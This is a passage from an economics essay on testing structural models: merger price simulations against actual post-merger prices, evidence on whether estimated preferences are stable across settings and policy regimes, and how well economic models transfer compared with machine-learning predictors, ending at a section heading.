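An economist forecasting how families will respond to a school subsidy needs a model of the families. The effects of a merger between competing firms are harder to forecast, because what people buy depends on the prices the firms set afterwards, so the economist also needs a model of the firms. Weinberg and Hosken (2008), in *Using Mergers to Test a Model of Oligopoly*, note that breaking up a completed merger is extremely costly, so antitrust authorities do nearly all their analysis in advance. One of their tools is merger simulation, which predicts prices after a merger from estimated demand and a model of how firms set prices. Many mergers go ahead, and economists can then compare the predicted prices with the actual ones.

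### From estimated demand to new prices

Suppose two private bus companies, A and B, run buses into the same city. Each charges $3 and carries 25% of commuters, and the other 50% drive. Economists have fitted a logit model to commuters' past choices and found that a dollar is worth α = 1 unit of utility.

They next need to know what it costs each company to carry one more passenger. They can seldom observe this directly, so they usually infer it by assuming that each firm charges the price that earns it the most profit, given what its rivals charge. Economists call this Bertrand competition. A company with fare p, cost c and share s earns (p − c)s per commuter in the city. At the most profitable fare, a tiny increase gains as much from the riders who stay as it loses from those who leave, so

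s + (p − c)(ds/dp) = 0.

In the logit model, ds/dp = −αs(1 − s), which gives

p − c = 1/[α(1 − s)].

The markup is therefore 1/0.75, or $1.33, and the cost is $1.67. *Markups, Market Power, and Mergers*, an online textbook chapter, explains that this step adds only one assumption about firms' behaviour to the demand estimates. But the rest of the forecast depends on that assumption, which nobody can check without separate cost data.

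Now give both companies to one owner. When A was independent, it lost $1.33 on every rider who left. A third of those riders would have switched to B, and the new owner still earns $1.33 on each of them, so raising fares has become less costly. For a firm with several products, the condition for the price of product j is

s_j + [sum over the firm's products k of (p_k − c_k)(ds_k/dp_j)] = 0.

In the logit model, this gives all of the firm's products the same markup, 1/[α(1 − S)], where S is their combined share. At the old shares the markup would be $2.00, but higher fares drive riders away, which lowers S and the markup with it. The fare that satisfies both the pricing condition and the logit formula is $3.36. Fares rise by 12%, and the share of commuters who drive rises from 50% to 59%. (The merger would leave fares at $3 only if it cut the cost per passenger by 40%, to $1.00.)

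Some simulations calibrate demand instead of estimating it, choosing parameters so that the model reproduces a few known figures. For example, if company A's accounts show a markup of $1.33, the pricing condition gives α = 1 without any study of commuters. In *Not All Simulations Are Alike*, Andrews and Ormosi (2026) reviewed 22 simulation models from 16 European Commission merger decisions between 2000 and 2018. Estimated models generally predicted smaller price rises than calibrated ones. The merging firms' models did not consistently predict smaller rises than the Commission's, and when both sides estimated their models, the predictions tended to converge. Andrews and Ormosi see this as a basis for restoring confidence in simulations. The results suggest that neither side was distorting its estimates much, but two models can also agree because they share a wrong assumption about pricing.

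### The exchange over mergers

In their 2010 criticism of structural work, Angrist and Pischke complained that economists had produced many merger simulations but little evidence that the simulations predicted well. They preferred to measure directly what past mergers had done to prices. Orley Ashenfelter and Daniel Hosken had recently done this for five mergers of American consumer brands and found that four had raised prices.

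Aviv Nevo and Michael Whinston replied that past mergers are a poor guide to a new one. The effect of a merger depends on how closely the two firms' products compete, which other firms sell similar products, and how much the merging firms save on costs. An authority examining a merger of two cereal makers will find few earlier cases like it, and it needs some theory to decide which of those are comparable. Past mergers are also not a random sample, because firms chose which mergers to propose and authorities chose which to allow.

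This is a good argument against using the average effect of past mergers as a forecast. It doesn't answer the request for evidence, because a completed merger can test a forecasting method even if its effects are little help in predicting those of the next merger. Nevo and Whinston accepted that such tests were worthwhile, and economists had already done a few.

### Tests on a handful of mergers

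Nevo made one of the first comparisons in a 2000 study of breakfast cereals. His main aim was to apply a richer demand model, in which tastes vary across consumers, to an ordinary consumer product. But his data also covered two mergers that went ahead, and the simulated price changes were close to the actual ones.

Craig Peters had less success predicting price changes after six US airline mergers. Weinberg and Hosken report that his nested logit predictions missed actual price changes by 11 percentage points on average and were too low every time. A more flexible demand model reduced the average error only to 9 points, and its predictions were too high for two of the six mergers. Errors this large make the forecasts of little use to an authority concerned about price rises of 5%.

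Weinberg and Hosken studied two mergers of well-known American brands that had looked likely to raise prices. One combined Pennzoil and Quaker State motor oil. In the other, the owner of Mrs. Butterworth's syrup bought the rival brand Log Cabin. Both markets had few brands, so the researchers could estimate demand without heavily restricting how buyers substitute between them. They fitted three kinds of demand model to pre-merger data, simulated the new prices, and then estimated the actual price effects from prices before and after the mergers.

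The motor-oil merger raised prices by about 4% to 8%, while the simulations mostly predicted increases of less than 5%. For the syrup merger, the simulations mostly predicted increases of 5% to 20%, but prices did not rise. An authority using these simulations to choose which of the two mergers to block would have chosen the syrup merger.

The most encouraging of the early tests came from Sweden, where two makers of painkillers merged. They had been the only competitors in the largest segment of the market, and buyers did not readily switch to other segments. Economists simulated the merger during the official investigation, before anyone knew how prices would change, and predicted that the merging firms would raise prices by 34%. In *Does Merger Simulation Work?*, Jonas Björnerstedt and Frank Verboven compared this prediction with actual prices over two years. The firms had raised prices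 by 42%, or by 35% relative to rivals, so the error was small compared with the price rise on either measure. The relative figure may understate the effect, because Bertrand competition implies that rivals also raise their prices when merging firms do.

### Preferences, costs or conduct?

An inaccurate prediction doesn't show which part of the simulation was wrong. Suppose that fares in the bus example rise only to $3.18, half the predicted increase. Commuters might be twice as sensitive to money as the economists thought, so that α is 2. Markups before the merger would then have been smaller, and a simulation with the right α would have predicted $3.18. Or α might be 1, and the merger might have cut the cost of carrying a passenger by 19%. The economists can use ridership to tell which explanation is right, because 59% of commuters now drive if α is 2, compared with 55% if it is 1.

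Weinberg and Hosken also compared demand before and after the mergers. Demand had shifted, but the shift explained only a small part of the errors. Changes in costs were not a convincing explanation either, because the cost of producing an extra unit would have had to change by more than 15% for the simulated prices to match the actual ones. The researchers thought this implausible given how firms make motor oil and syrup. The simulated prices for motor oil were too low, so the merger would have had to make production more expensive to explain the error.

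That points to the firms' conduct, meaning how they compete, but it doesn't rule out errors in the demand models. Estimating the same formula again on new data won't reveal that the formula is wrong. How far a merged firm raises its prices depends on how quickly buyers leave as prices rise, and data from before the merger may contain no prices that high. Weinberg and Hosken describe simulations that offer some reassurance, in which the logit model predicted the effects of mergers reasonably well even when the simulated consumers did not follow it.

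Peters concluded that most of what his airline simulations failed to explain came from the supply side, and that departures from the assumed conduct were an important part of it. Economists can also check inferred costs in industries where production is simple enough to measure the true cost. David Genesove and Wallace Mullin found that inferred and measured costs were close when firms priced fairly competitively, but two later studies found that the inferred costs were too high on average.

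The clearest evidence of a change in conduct comes from American beer. Miller and Coors combined their US operations in 2008, and soon afterwards the prices of their beers and those of their main rival, Anheuser-Busch, rose abruptly. Nathan Miller and Matthew Weinberg rejected the hypothesis that Bertrand competition with one fewer firm could explain these increases. They estimated that prices were 6% to 8% higher than they would have been under such competition. The merger had apparently made it easier for the remaining firms to keep prices high together, which antitrust economists call a coordinated effect. A standard simulation assumes there is no such effect, so it would have under-predicted the price rise even with perfect estimates of beer drinkers' preferences.

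Christian Rojas had earlier found that Bertrand competition predicted quite well how US beer prices would respond to a large excise tax increase. If both studies are right, the way brewers set prices stayed the same after the tax increase but changed after the merger, so in Hurwicz's terms it was structural only for the tax increase. The way firms set prices may also limit what an authority achieves by making merging firms sell some of their brands. Yann Delaprez studied a large sale of this kind in the US beer market and found that price coordination eliminated about 80% to 133% of the welfare gains.

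One response is to assume less about conduct. *Enhancing the Merger Simulation Toolkit with ML/AI* (2025) uses machine learning to estimate how firms' prices depend on market conditions, and applies the method to the merger of American Airlines and US Airways. The standard simulation predicted an average price rise of 6.66% but a median of only 1.45%, because it predicted rises of up to 40% on a few routes that the merger left close to monopoly. The machine-learning model predicted an average rise of 2.16%, and its mean squared error against the prices that followed was 67, compared with 366 for the standard model. The standard model's assumption of Bertrand competition seems to have exaggerated how much a near-monopolist would raise prices on those few routes. The machine-learning model needs rich data, and because it estimates conduct from the period before a merger, it could still miss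 a change like the one in beer.

Cost savings add a further complication, because firms may not pass them on to customers. Andrew Sweeting and his co-authors study a merged firm whose rivals cannot see how much it has saved. If the firm cuts its price, its rivals will learn that its costs are low and price more aggressively, so it has a reason to keep its price up. A simulation that included the savings but ignored this incentive would predict prices that are too low.

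### One hundred and one mergers

Tests on one, two or six mergers can show that simulations sometimes fail, but not how often. In *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Merger Simulations*, Bhattacharya, Illanes and colleagues (2026) compared predicted and actual price changes for 101 mergers in packaged consumer goods, such as supermarket food and household products. The simulations typically predicted larger price changes than actually occurred. But they identified the mergers with large price changes better than the two simpler kinds of screen the researchers also tried.

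One of these is the structural presumption, which treats a merger as suspect if it makes a market too concentrated. Authorities usually measure concentration by summing the squares of the firms' percentage shares. A merger of two firms with 25% each raises this index by 2 × 25 × 25 = 1,250 points, whether or not buyers see their products as close substitutes. The other kind of screen approximates the merger's effect without solving for new prices. In the bus example, a common version multiplies the share of A's departing riders who switch to B (a third) by the markup on each ($1.33), which gives 44 cents. The full simulation predicts a rise of 36 cents because it also accounts for how many riders leave as fares go up.

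The ranking result matters more than the over-prediction, because the average merger in this industry does very little to prices. Bhattacharya, Illanes and Stillerman (2023), in *Merger Effects and Antitrust Enforcement*, measured the effects of 47 large deals that spanned 129 product markets between 2006 and 2017. The average price change was between −0.6% and 1.0%, depending on the method, but the standard deviation was between 4.0 and 7.5 percentage points. Somebody who predicted no change for every merger would be nearly right on average and would never spot a harmful one. (These "actual" effects are themselves estimates of what the merger changed. The April 2023 draft, which described its sample as retail mergers, put the average at 1.5%.)

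An authority can also allow for over-prediction if the error is consistent. If simulations always predicted twice the true rise, it could challenge mergers with a predicted rise above 10% to stop those that would raise prices by more than 5%. But the errors for syrup and motor oil went in opposite directions, so no single correction would have fixed both. The evidence that simulations can rank mergers comes from 101 mergers, and is much stronger than Weinberg and Hosken's evidence that they can't, which comes from two. However, a simulation that ranks mergers well can still be badly wrong about the merger under review.

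Equitable Growth's *A large-scale evaluation of merger simulations*, a description of a grant for the project, lists cost savings and coordinated effects as possible sources of systematic error. The predictions in this sample were typically too high, which looks more like the result of savings, because savings push prices below the prediction while coordination pushes them above it. Coordination could still have raised prices in some mergers, with larger savings hiding the effect. The simulations may also have overstated how much the merging firms' products competed with each other, which would be an error about preferences. Some of the over-prediction may also come from the choice of mergers.

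### Mergers that never took place

Economists can test a simulation only on a merger that firms proposed and the authorities allowed. In the older studies, researchers also selected which of these mergers to examine. Ashenfelter and Hosken chose mergers because they seemed likely to raise prices, and almost all the early studies that Weinberg and Hosken list found at least some price increase. The more comprehensive set of consumer-goods mergers had an average effect on prices close to zero.

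The authorities' decisions can make an unbiased simulation look biased. Suppose that a simulation predicts a price rise of 8% for each of 100 proposed mergers. Half would raise prices by 12% and half by 4%, so the simulation is right on average. Using company documents and interviews with customers, the authority identifies and blocks three-quarters of the worse half. About 12 of the worse mergers and all 50 of the milder ones go ahead, and prices rise by an average of about 5.6%. A researcher who sees only the completed mergers will conclude that the simulation overpredicts price rises.

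Bhattacharya and colleagues (2023) estimated that American agencies act as if they challenge mergers they expect to raise prices by more than a threshold between 4.8% and 6.3%. When a merger with a high simulated price rise went ahead, the agencies may well have had other evidence that the true rise would be smaller. Simulations could therefore be more accurate for the mergers agencies block than for the ones they allow. Nobody can check this directly, because a blocked merger has no post-merger prices to compare with the forecast.

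Firms' decisions about which mergers to propose create a different bias, which Metcalfe, Sollaci and Syverson (2026) analyse in *Proposed Mergers Where Efficiencies Are Needed Most Might Be the Least Likely*. Suppose a merger can bring its owners $10 million or $2 million from higher prices and, separately, $10 million or $2 million from lower costs, with all four combinations equally common. If arranging a merger costs $8 million, firms will propose all but those that bring only $4 million in total. Among the proposed mergers, all of those that add little market power have large savings, but only half of those that add a lot do. Market power and savings are therefore negatively related among proposed mergers, even though they are unrelated among all possible ones. Metcalfe and colleagues show that this happens under very general conditions, and that making mergers harder to propose would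 strengthen the negative relationship.

This should help a simulation that ignores cost savings to rank mergers correctly. Savings are most likely to hold prices down in the mergers where it predicts small price rises, so the actual price effects vary more between mergers than the predicted ones. The authorities' choices may make the ranking less accurate if they allow mergers with a lot of market power mainly when they expect large savings. It is hard to say which effect is stronger among the 101 mergers.

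Selection also affects the comparison with simpler screens, even though every method was tested on the same mergers. If agencies rely heavily on concentration when deciding which mergers to challenge, those that go through despite raising concentration a lot will be unusually harmless, and concentration will look like a worse guide than it is. The same could happen to simulations, to the extent that agencies use them.

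Economists can also test more directly whether a completed merger helped or harmed consumers. Alfano, Carnehl and Stahl (2026) show in *A Sufficient Statistics Approach to Merger Evaluation* that, in a standard model of competition between firms with several products, a merger benefits consumers if and only if it raises the merging firms' combined revenue. In the bus example, the higher fares cut revenue from $1.50 to $1.38 per commuter. The test requires company accounts and an estimate of what revenue would have been without the merger, but no price simulation. The researchers linked European Commission merger decisions to firms' accounts to apply the test to many mergers at once. It too works only for mergers that went ahead.

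## Are estimated preferences stable?

Forecasts of prices after a merger or of voucher use can fail even if people's preferences never change. To test whether preferences are stable, economists have compared the same people's choices across settings and years, and the same model's estimates before and after a policy change.

### Stigler and Becker's proposal

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, proposed that economists should assume tastes are stable and much the same for everyone, and look for differences in prices and incomes to explain differences in behaviour. Economists had traditionally stopped looking once they traced a difference in behaviour to tastes.

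One of Stigler and Becker's examples was Alfred Marshall's remark that the more good music people hear, the more they want. Stigler and Becker assume that people want music appreciation, which takes listening time and skill to produce, and that listening builds the skill. A novice whose time is worth $20 an hour might get one unit of appreciation from an hour of listening, so each unit costs her $20. With practice she gets two units an hour, so each costs $10, and she consumes more although her tastes are the same. If her consumption rises from 5 units a week to 16, her listening time rises from 5 hours to 8, but if her consumption rises only to 8 units, her listening time falls to 4 hours.

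Heroin works the other way, because past use reduces the euphoria from each dose. If a dose becomes half as effective, a user who cuts back from 10 units of euphoria to 8 needs 16 doses instead of 10. In this account, people become addicted to heroin because their demand for euphoria responds little to its cost, whereas the usual view is that addiction makes demand unresponsive.

Stigler and Becker admitted that nobody could prove their proposal directly, and wanted economists to judge it by how much it explained. Its wide reach also makes it hard to refute, since an economist can nearly always explain a change in behaviour by adding some unseen skill or cost. Jacobs (2016) writes in *Accounting for Changing Tastes* that economists have mostly dealt with changing tastes by adding things to the utility function, such as habits, status or emotions. Specific versions of the proposal can fail,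 however. For example, the theory of addiction implies that a cigarette tax will reduce addicts' smoking relatively little, so a large reduction would count against it.

Lasting differences in choices among people with the same prices, incomes, information and experience would be evidence against fixed tastes in general. Researchers can't hold all of these constant, but they can randomly change people's circumstances. Dasgupta, Gangadharan and colleagues (2014) did this in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* and found that willingness to take risks and to compete was consistent with Stigler and Becker's framework. Confidence seemed to depend on past experience.

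Forecasting requires the estimated parameter itself to stay the same. In the earlier example of commuters who came to like the bus, Stigler and Becker could say that the riders had acquired a skill and their tastes hadn't changed. But a forecast of bus use that left out the skill would still be too low.

### Home and car insurance

Insurance is useful for testing whether preferences are stable, because the same household often buys several kinds. Each policy has a deductible, the part of a loss that the household pays itself. Suppose a household can lower its home deductible from $1,000 to $500 for an extra $40 a year. If its chance of making a claim is 5%, the lower deductible saves it an average of $25, so by accepting it pays $15 to reduce its risk. Under a standard utility function, it would accept only if it would also pay at least $3.30 to avoid a coin flip to win or lose $100.

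The household can lower its car deductible by the same $500 for $60. The chance of a claim is 10%, so the lower deductible would save it $50 on average, but the household declines. Declining implies that it would pay at most $1.40 to avoid the coin flip. No single degree of risk aversion fits both choices.

Barseghyan, Prince and Teitelbaum (2011), in *Are Risk Preferences Stable Across Contexts?*, tested actual deductible choices in a similar way and rejected the hypothesis that risk preferences are stable. Many households appeared more risk-averse when insuring their homes than when insuring their cars. The result held under several alternative assumptions, but their test assumes that households know their true chances of making a claim. If the household in the example thinks its chance of a home claim is 10%, it expects to save $50 for $40, so it would accept even if it didn't mind risk,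 and its two choices would be consistent.

People may also know the chances but give small ones extra weight when they decide. Barseghyan, Molinari and Teitelbaum (2016), in *Inference under stability of risk preferences*, used a model that allows for this and other departures from standard theory. They computed a range of possible preferences for each household, then narrowed it by assuming that the household had the same preferences for all three kinds of insurance it bought. This is a useful way to learn more from limited data, but the narrowed ranges can't be evidence that preferences are stable because they rely on that assumption.

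### Who takes more risk?

A weaker form of stability is that people who take more risk than others in one setting also do so elsewhere. Suppose three households' home insurance choices imply that they would pay $2, $4 and $6 to avoid the coin flip, while their car insurance choices imply $1, $2 and $3. Each household's amount differs between the two types of insurance, but the households rank in the same order.

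In *How General Are Risk Preferences?* (2012), Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues tested whether people rank similarly in risk aversion across settings, because comparing levels of risk aversion requires more assumptions about each setting, such as what people expect to claim. They studied 12,752 American employees of Alcoa, an aluminium company. The workers chose their health, prescription-drug and dental insurance, two kinds of disability insurance, and the share of their pension contributions to put in nearly riskless funds. In 2004 the company replaced its health, drug and dental plans, so workers could not keep their old ones.

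The ranking held fairly well within insurance. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.59 between the two kinds of disability cover and 0.40 between health and drug cover. For less similar kinds of insurance it was around 0.2. A worker's other insurance choices were about four times as useful for predicting a given insurance choice as a detailed set of demographic facts. Pension choices, however, had correlations of only 0.03 to 0.06 with the insurance choices.

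Low correlations don't prove that preferences differ between settings. Suppose 100 workers have perfectly stable preferences, but prices in one setting lead all but the least cautious worker to take the safe option, while prices in another lead only the most cautious worker to take it. The correlation between the two choices is about 0.01. Einav and colleagues therefore also allowed risk aversion to be higher or lower in each setting by an amount common to all workers, and found that just over 30% of workers made choices that could then fit one degree of risk aversion in all six settings.

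They also found that health insurance and pension choices were more closely related among workers who were older, better paid or more active in managing their investments, but the correlation was below 0.1 even for these groups. These workers may have more consistent preferences, or they may make fewer mistakes.

A ranking that is stable across some choices may not hold for others. Barseghyan, Teitelbaum and Xu (2018) compared three deductible choices with two choices of how much liability insurance to buy, where much more money is at stake. Households kept their ranking across choices with stakes of the same size, but not across choices with very different stakes. Differences in wealth and access to credit did not seem to explain why the ranking changed.

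An insurer can use a ranking of customers by risk aversion to see which are likely to want more cover, but a government usually needs the level of risk aversion too. In the earlier example of unemployment benefits, the same benefit was too high if risk aversion was 2 and too low if it was 4. Economists often take an estimate of risk aversion from one setting and use it in a model of another, but the insurance evidence gives little support for doing that, especially when the stakes are very different.

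### Measuring the same people again

Economists also measure preferences with experiments, for example by asking people to choose between a safe payment and a gamble, or between money now and more money later. *Stability of Experimental and Survey Measures of Risk, Time, and Social Preferences* (Chuang and Schechter, 2015) collects studies that measured the same people at least twice. The table shows the correlations between earlier and later measurements.

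| Preference | All studies with a reported correlation | Leaving out samples under 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to risk | −0.38 to 0.68 | 0.13 to 0.55 |
| Patience | 0.004 to 0.75 | 0.09 to 0.68 |
| Social preferences, such as generosity and trust | −0.15 to 0.69 | 0.12 to 0.28 (one study) |

Most of the correlations were positive and statistically significant, but Chuang and Schechter suspect that researchers who found no relationship were less likely to publish.

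Chuang and Schechter also followed households in rural Paraguay between 2002 and 2010. Experimental measures of risk aversion were essentially uncorrelated over time, and those of patience and social preferences were only weakly correlated. Answers to survey questions about social preferences, however, were quite stable. Illness, theft and lost income had no clear effect on the measures. The typical participant had five years of schooling, and Chuang and Schechter think many may have found the experiments hard to understand.

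Noise can produce a low correlation even when preferences never change. If half the variation in people's scores comes from confusion or chance, and the errors are unrelated, perfectly stable preferences give a correlation of 0.5. In general, if the amount of noise is the same each time,

observed correlation = correlation of true preferences × share of variation due to true preferences.

To separate the two, researchers can repeat a test after a few days, when preferences have presumably not changed, and again after a few years. If the correlation is 0.6 after a few days and 0.3 after two years, the correlation of true preferences over the two years is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, so they have changed a good deal. If it is 0.6 both times, noise explains the whole shortfall. (People who remember their first answers will make the test look more reliable than it is.)

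Chuang and Schechter found no obvious tendency for correlations to be lower over longer intervals. Drifting preferences should make the correlation fall with time, so this suggests that noise is a large part of the problem. The comparison is rough, though, because the studies used very different people and methods. *Measuring time and risk preferences* reported high reliability and stability for its measures, which were related to people's financial decisions but had little connection with decisions in other areas.

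Noise in measured preferences harms forecasts for a whole population less than forecasts for one person, because some of the errors cancel out. But it still exaggerates how much people differ. If half the variance in scores is noise, the standard deviation of measured preferences is about 41% too large, which can distort a prediction of how many people will respond to a subsidy.

Correlations also miss changes that affect everybody equally. If a recession made everyone more cautious by the same amount, the correlation between their caution before and after would still be 1, but a forecast based on the old level of caution would be wrong. One study that Chuang and Schechter cite found that a sample of Italian investors became more risk-averse as a group after the financial crisis.

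### Stability across monetary regimes

After Lucas's critique, many economists expected models of optimizing households and firms to be more stable when policy changed than equations fitted to past behaviour. Estrella and Fuhrer (1999), in *Are “Deep” Parameters Stable?*, tested both kinds on American data from 1966 to 1997. They used the break in policy of October 1979, when the Federal Reserve, under its new chairman Paul Volcker, changed how it conducted monetary policy.

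In the optimizing models, inflation depends on the inflation people expect next quarter and on how far output is above or below its normal level. Output depends on expected output and the interest rate minus expected inflation. Economists had derived both equations from the decisions of households and firms with rational expectations. The simpler model predicted inflation and output from their past values and those of a few other variables. Estrella and Fuhrer fitted each model twice, once with the same parameters before and after 1979 and once with different ones, and compared the fit. In both cases, they let the Federal Reserve's behaviour change.

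Allowing different parameters improved the simpler model's fit by no more than chance could easily produce (p = 0.35). Tests rejected stability for a version of the optimizing model with persistent shocks (p = 0.0015), and far more strongly for the basic version. When the date of the break was chosen from the data, tests rejected stability for all three models, though less strongly for the simpler one (p = 0.019).

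These results don't show that tastes changed. Estrella and Fuhrer note that an optimizing model can be unstable because it misdescribes people's goals, their constraints or how they form expectations. In the basic optimizing model, only the constants had shifted, which reflects a change in the average levels of inflation and output. The parameters describing how inflation responds to output, and output to interest rates, passed the test, but the model fitted the data so badly that the test could hardly have detected a change in them.

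Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez (2008), in *How Structural Are Structural Parameters?*, estimated a model in which parameters could drift over time and people took the drift into account. They found strong evidence of drift in US data, both in the central bank's policy rule and in how often firms changed prices and households changed wages. The pricing parameters moved with inflation, which supports critics of models with a fixed Calvo parameter.

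If the share of firms that change their prices each quarter rises from 25% to 50% when inflation is high, the average price lasts two quarters instead of four. A model estimated when inflation was low would then make prices respond too slowly. Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez illustrate drift in policy and pricing, so their results provide little evidence about whether patience or risk aversion also drifts.

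### Fines that increase lateness

A policy can also change the motives that a model holds fixed. In 1998 Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. After four weeks, six of the centres began fining parents 10 shekels, about $3, for collecting a child more than ten minutes late. Late pickups at those centres roughly doubled, and they stayed at the higher level after the centres dropped the fine about three months later.

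A model that estimated how parents value time and money before the fine would have predicted that the fine would reduce lateness. Suppose a parent feels guilty about keeping a teacher waiting and would pay $5 to avoid the guilt. If a $3 fine makes lateness feel like a service she is buying, the guilt disappears and being late costs her only the $3. When the fine ends, being late costs her nothing unless the guilt returns.

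Gneezy and Rustichini also considered an explanation in which parents' motives do not change. Before the fine, parents may have worried that a centre would respond to repeated lateness with something serious, such as refusing to keep the child. They would have learned from the small fine that the consequences were mild, and they would still have known this after the fine ended. To distinguish a change in beliefs from a change in motives, a centre could fine nobody but promise some parents that nothing will happen if they are late. If those parents start arriving late as often as the parents who had to pay, beliefs are probably the main reason.

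### Changed preferences, missing factors or noise

Estimates can be unstable because preferences changed, the model left something out, or the measurements were noisy. Repeating a measurement after a short time reveals much of the noise, but a factor missing from the model will produce the same wrong estimate each time, so finding it requires different data.

For the insurance choices, researchers could ask households how likely they think a claim is and use the answers in the model instead of the true chances. If inattention is the problem, sending a randomly chosen group a clear comparison of their deductibles should make their choices more consistent.

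Choices that do not involve money can also help show whether preferences have changed. Chuang and Schechter describe a study in which low-income Americans were more impatient about money just before payday than just after. In choices that did not involve money, they were no more impatient before payday than after, so the researchers suspected that a shortage of cash, rather than a change in preferences, explained the difference.

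The food-spending forecast for Mexico probably failed because payments to mothers gave them more say over the household budget. Alex Armand and co-authors studied a similar programme in North Macedonia that paid mothers in some municipalities and fathers in others, chosen at random. Paying mothers rather than fathers raised the share of spending that went on food by about 4% to 5%. A model that treats each household as one person with fixed preferences cannot explain this, because it implies that the recipient makes no difference.

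Showing that preferences themselves have changed is hardest, because researchers have to rule out every other explanation. In Nepal, women who were randomly offered savings accounts became more patient and more willing to take risks than women who were not, according to a study that Chuang and Schechter cite. The accounts may have changed the women's tastes, or savings may have made a bad outcome easier to bear. Researchers could test the second explanation by giving some of the women without accounts an equal financial cushion. If those women became just as willing to take risks, the cushion would be enough to explain the difference in risk-taking.

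These distinctions matter for forecasting because each problem has a different remedy. Researchers can reduce noise by measuring people more often, and they can add beliefs or bargaining to a model if they have the data. If the policy itself changes preferences, they need evidence of how it does so, which data from before the policy may not contain. For example, even a perfect measure of parents' guilt before the day-care centres introduced a fine might not have shown whether the fine would remove that guilt.

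## Do economic models transfer better than flexible predictors?

A government that distrusts an economic model because preferences may shift still needs a way to forecast. The main alternative is a machine-learning method that assumes little about why people choose as they do and looks for patterns in their choices. Such methods often predict very well in the setting their data came from. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, cites studies in which they predicted bargaining outcomes, choices under uncertainty, and people's future jobs and wages more accurately than economic models did.

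In some simpler problems, flexible predictors have little room to do better than economic models. Liang describes a measure called completeness, which is the share of the possible improvement over a naive guess that a model achieves. Suppose a naive guess has an average error of 100, the best possible rule has an error of 60, and the economic model has an error of 64. The model reduces the error by 36 of a possible 40 points, so it is 90% complete. Several studies of choices between lotteries, and one of cooperation in a repeated game, found economic models nearly complete.

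Neither result shows which approach to trust under a new policy, because there are no data yet from the setting the policy creates. A more relevant test is to train both kinds of method in one setting and compare their predictions in another.

### Valuing lotteries in 44 groups of people

Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, made such a comparison using experiments in which people valued lotteries. Each lottery had two possible prizes, and each person stated a certainty equivalent, the sure sum they considered just as good as the lottery. The data came from 14 papers and covered 44 groups of participants, or subject pools, with between 72 and 8,906 valuations in each.

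The contest included two main economic models. In expected utility theory, people weight the utility of each prize by its probability, and a single parameter describes their aversion to risk. Prospect theory treats gains and losses differently and lets people misjudge probabilities. In the version used here, a prize with probability p gets the weight

w(p) = δp^γ / [δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ].

With δ = 1 and γ = 0.5, for example, a 10% chance is treated as a 25% chance. Two more parameters describe how the value of money changes with the size of gains and losses.

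The flexible methods were a random forest and a kernel regression. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts lotteries into groups by simple questions, such as whether the larger prize exceeds $20, and uses a group's average valuation as its prediction for every lottery in that group. Kernel regression predicts a lottery's value mainly from the values people gave to similar lotteries.

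When Andrews and colleagues trained and tested the methods on different observations from the same pool, both flexible methods predicted better than both economic models in 38 of the 44 pools, though the margins were modest. On average, prospect theory's error was 6% larger than the random forest's, and expected utility's was 21% larger.

### Transfer error

The researchers then trained each method on one pool, used it to predict valuations in another, and measured its performance in three ways. Suppose prospect theory, fitted to French subjects, predicts German valuations with a root-mean-squared error of $6 (a measure that gives large misses extra weight). This $6 is the raw transfer error. If the same model fitted to the Germans would have an error of $5, the transfer deterioration is 6/5 = 1.2. If the best of all the methods fitted to the Germans would have an error of $4, the transfer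 shortfall is 6/4 = 1.5. The shortfall adjusts for some pools being harder to predict than others, whatever the method.

With 44 pools, there are 44 × 43 = 1,892 ways to choose one for training and another for testing. The paper gets a range for the error in a new pool by dropping the lowest 5% and the highest 5% of the 1,892 errors. If the new pool comes from the same population as the other 44, each of the 1,980 ordered pairs among the 45 is equally likely to be the one whose error is being predicted. Of these pairs, 1,892, or 95.6%, involve only the original 44 pools. The range therefore covers the new error with probability at least 0.90 × 0.956, or 86%. This guarantee doesn't require any assumption about how people value lotteries.

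| Method | Raw transfer error | Transfer shortfall | Transfer deterioration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | $2.56 to $16.41 | 1.04 to 2.14 | 1.00 to 1.30 |
| Prospect theory | $2.46 to $15.99 | 1.02 to 2.62 | 1.00 to 1.82 |
| Random forest | $2.71 to $31.39 | 1.02 to 6.42 | 1.02 to 6.42 |
| Kernel regression | $2.75 to $33.62 | 1.02 to 5.33 | 1.01 to 5.29 |

The lower ends are almost the same, but the flexible methods' upper ends are about twice as high for raw error, and more than twice as high for the other two measures in most comparisons. The random forest was actually more accurate than prospect theory in about 35% of the pairs, though rarely by much. In the worst case its error was almost 33 times as large. So the case for the economic models is mostly that they avoid disasters. (Expected utility, the worst performer within pools, has the lowest upper end for shortfall.)

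A new pool might not resemble the 44, so Andrews and colleagues reweighted the target pools in every possible way, including those most favourable to the random forest. Under every weighting, the 95.4th percentile of error was no higher for prospect theory than for the forest.

### Why the flexible methods fell behind

The flexible methods' poor transfer does not appear to come from overfitting, meaning that they learned quirks of one group that other groups don't share. A test of this explanation used 30 pools from a single study that ran in 30 countries. In 29 of them people valued the same 28 lotteries, and in the other they valued 24 of those. If the flexible methods were learning national quirks, they should have transferred badly here too, but the ranges for raw error were indistinguishable across methods, and the other two measures differed only slightly.

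Next they regrouped the same data by lottery, so that each method was trained on everyone's valuations of one lottery and then predicted valuations of another. The economic models' advantage was larger than in the main comparison.

A simplified case from the paper shows why. Suppose people value a 50% chance of $10 at $3. A decision tree trained on this one fact predicts $3 for every lottery. Expected utility also fits it, with a utility of roughly z^0.58 for a prize of z dollars. In another country, people value the same lottery at $4, and both methods miss by $1. The predictions differ for a lottery that pays $20 with a 10% chance and $10 otherwise, which people value at $11. Expected utility predicts just under $11, while the tree still predicts $3, even though the lottery always pays at least $10.

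The lotteries alone, without anyone's valuations, also predicted how badly the forest would do relative to prospect theory. The best single predictor was whether the prizes varied in the training data. In three pools they never did, and after training on one of those, the forest's error averaged about 5.5 times that of prospect theory, compared with 1.4 times otherwise. Training on three pools at once considerably narrowed the range of the forest's errors, presumably because the training data then included more kinds of lottery.

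This is good evidence for one part of the structural argument. An economic model helps when the options change, because it contains a rule for relating one option to another. It gave little advantage when only the people changed.

### Cash for schooling, from Mexico to Morocco

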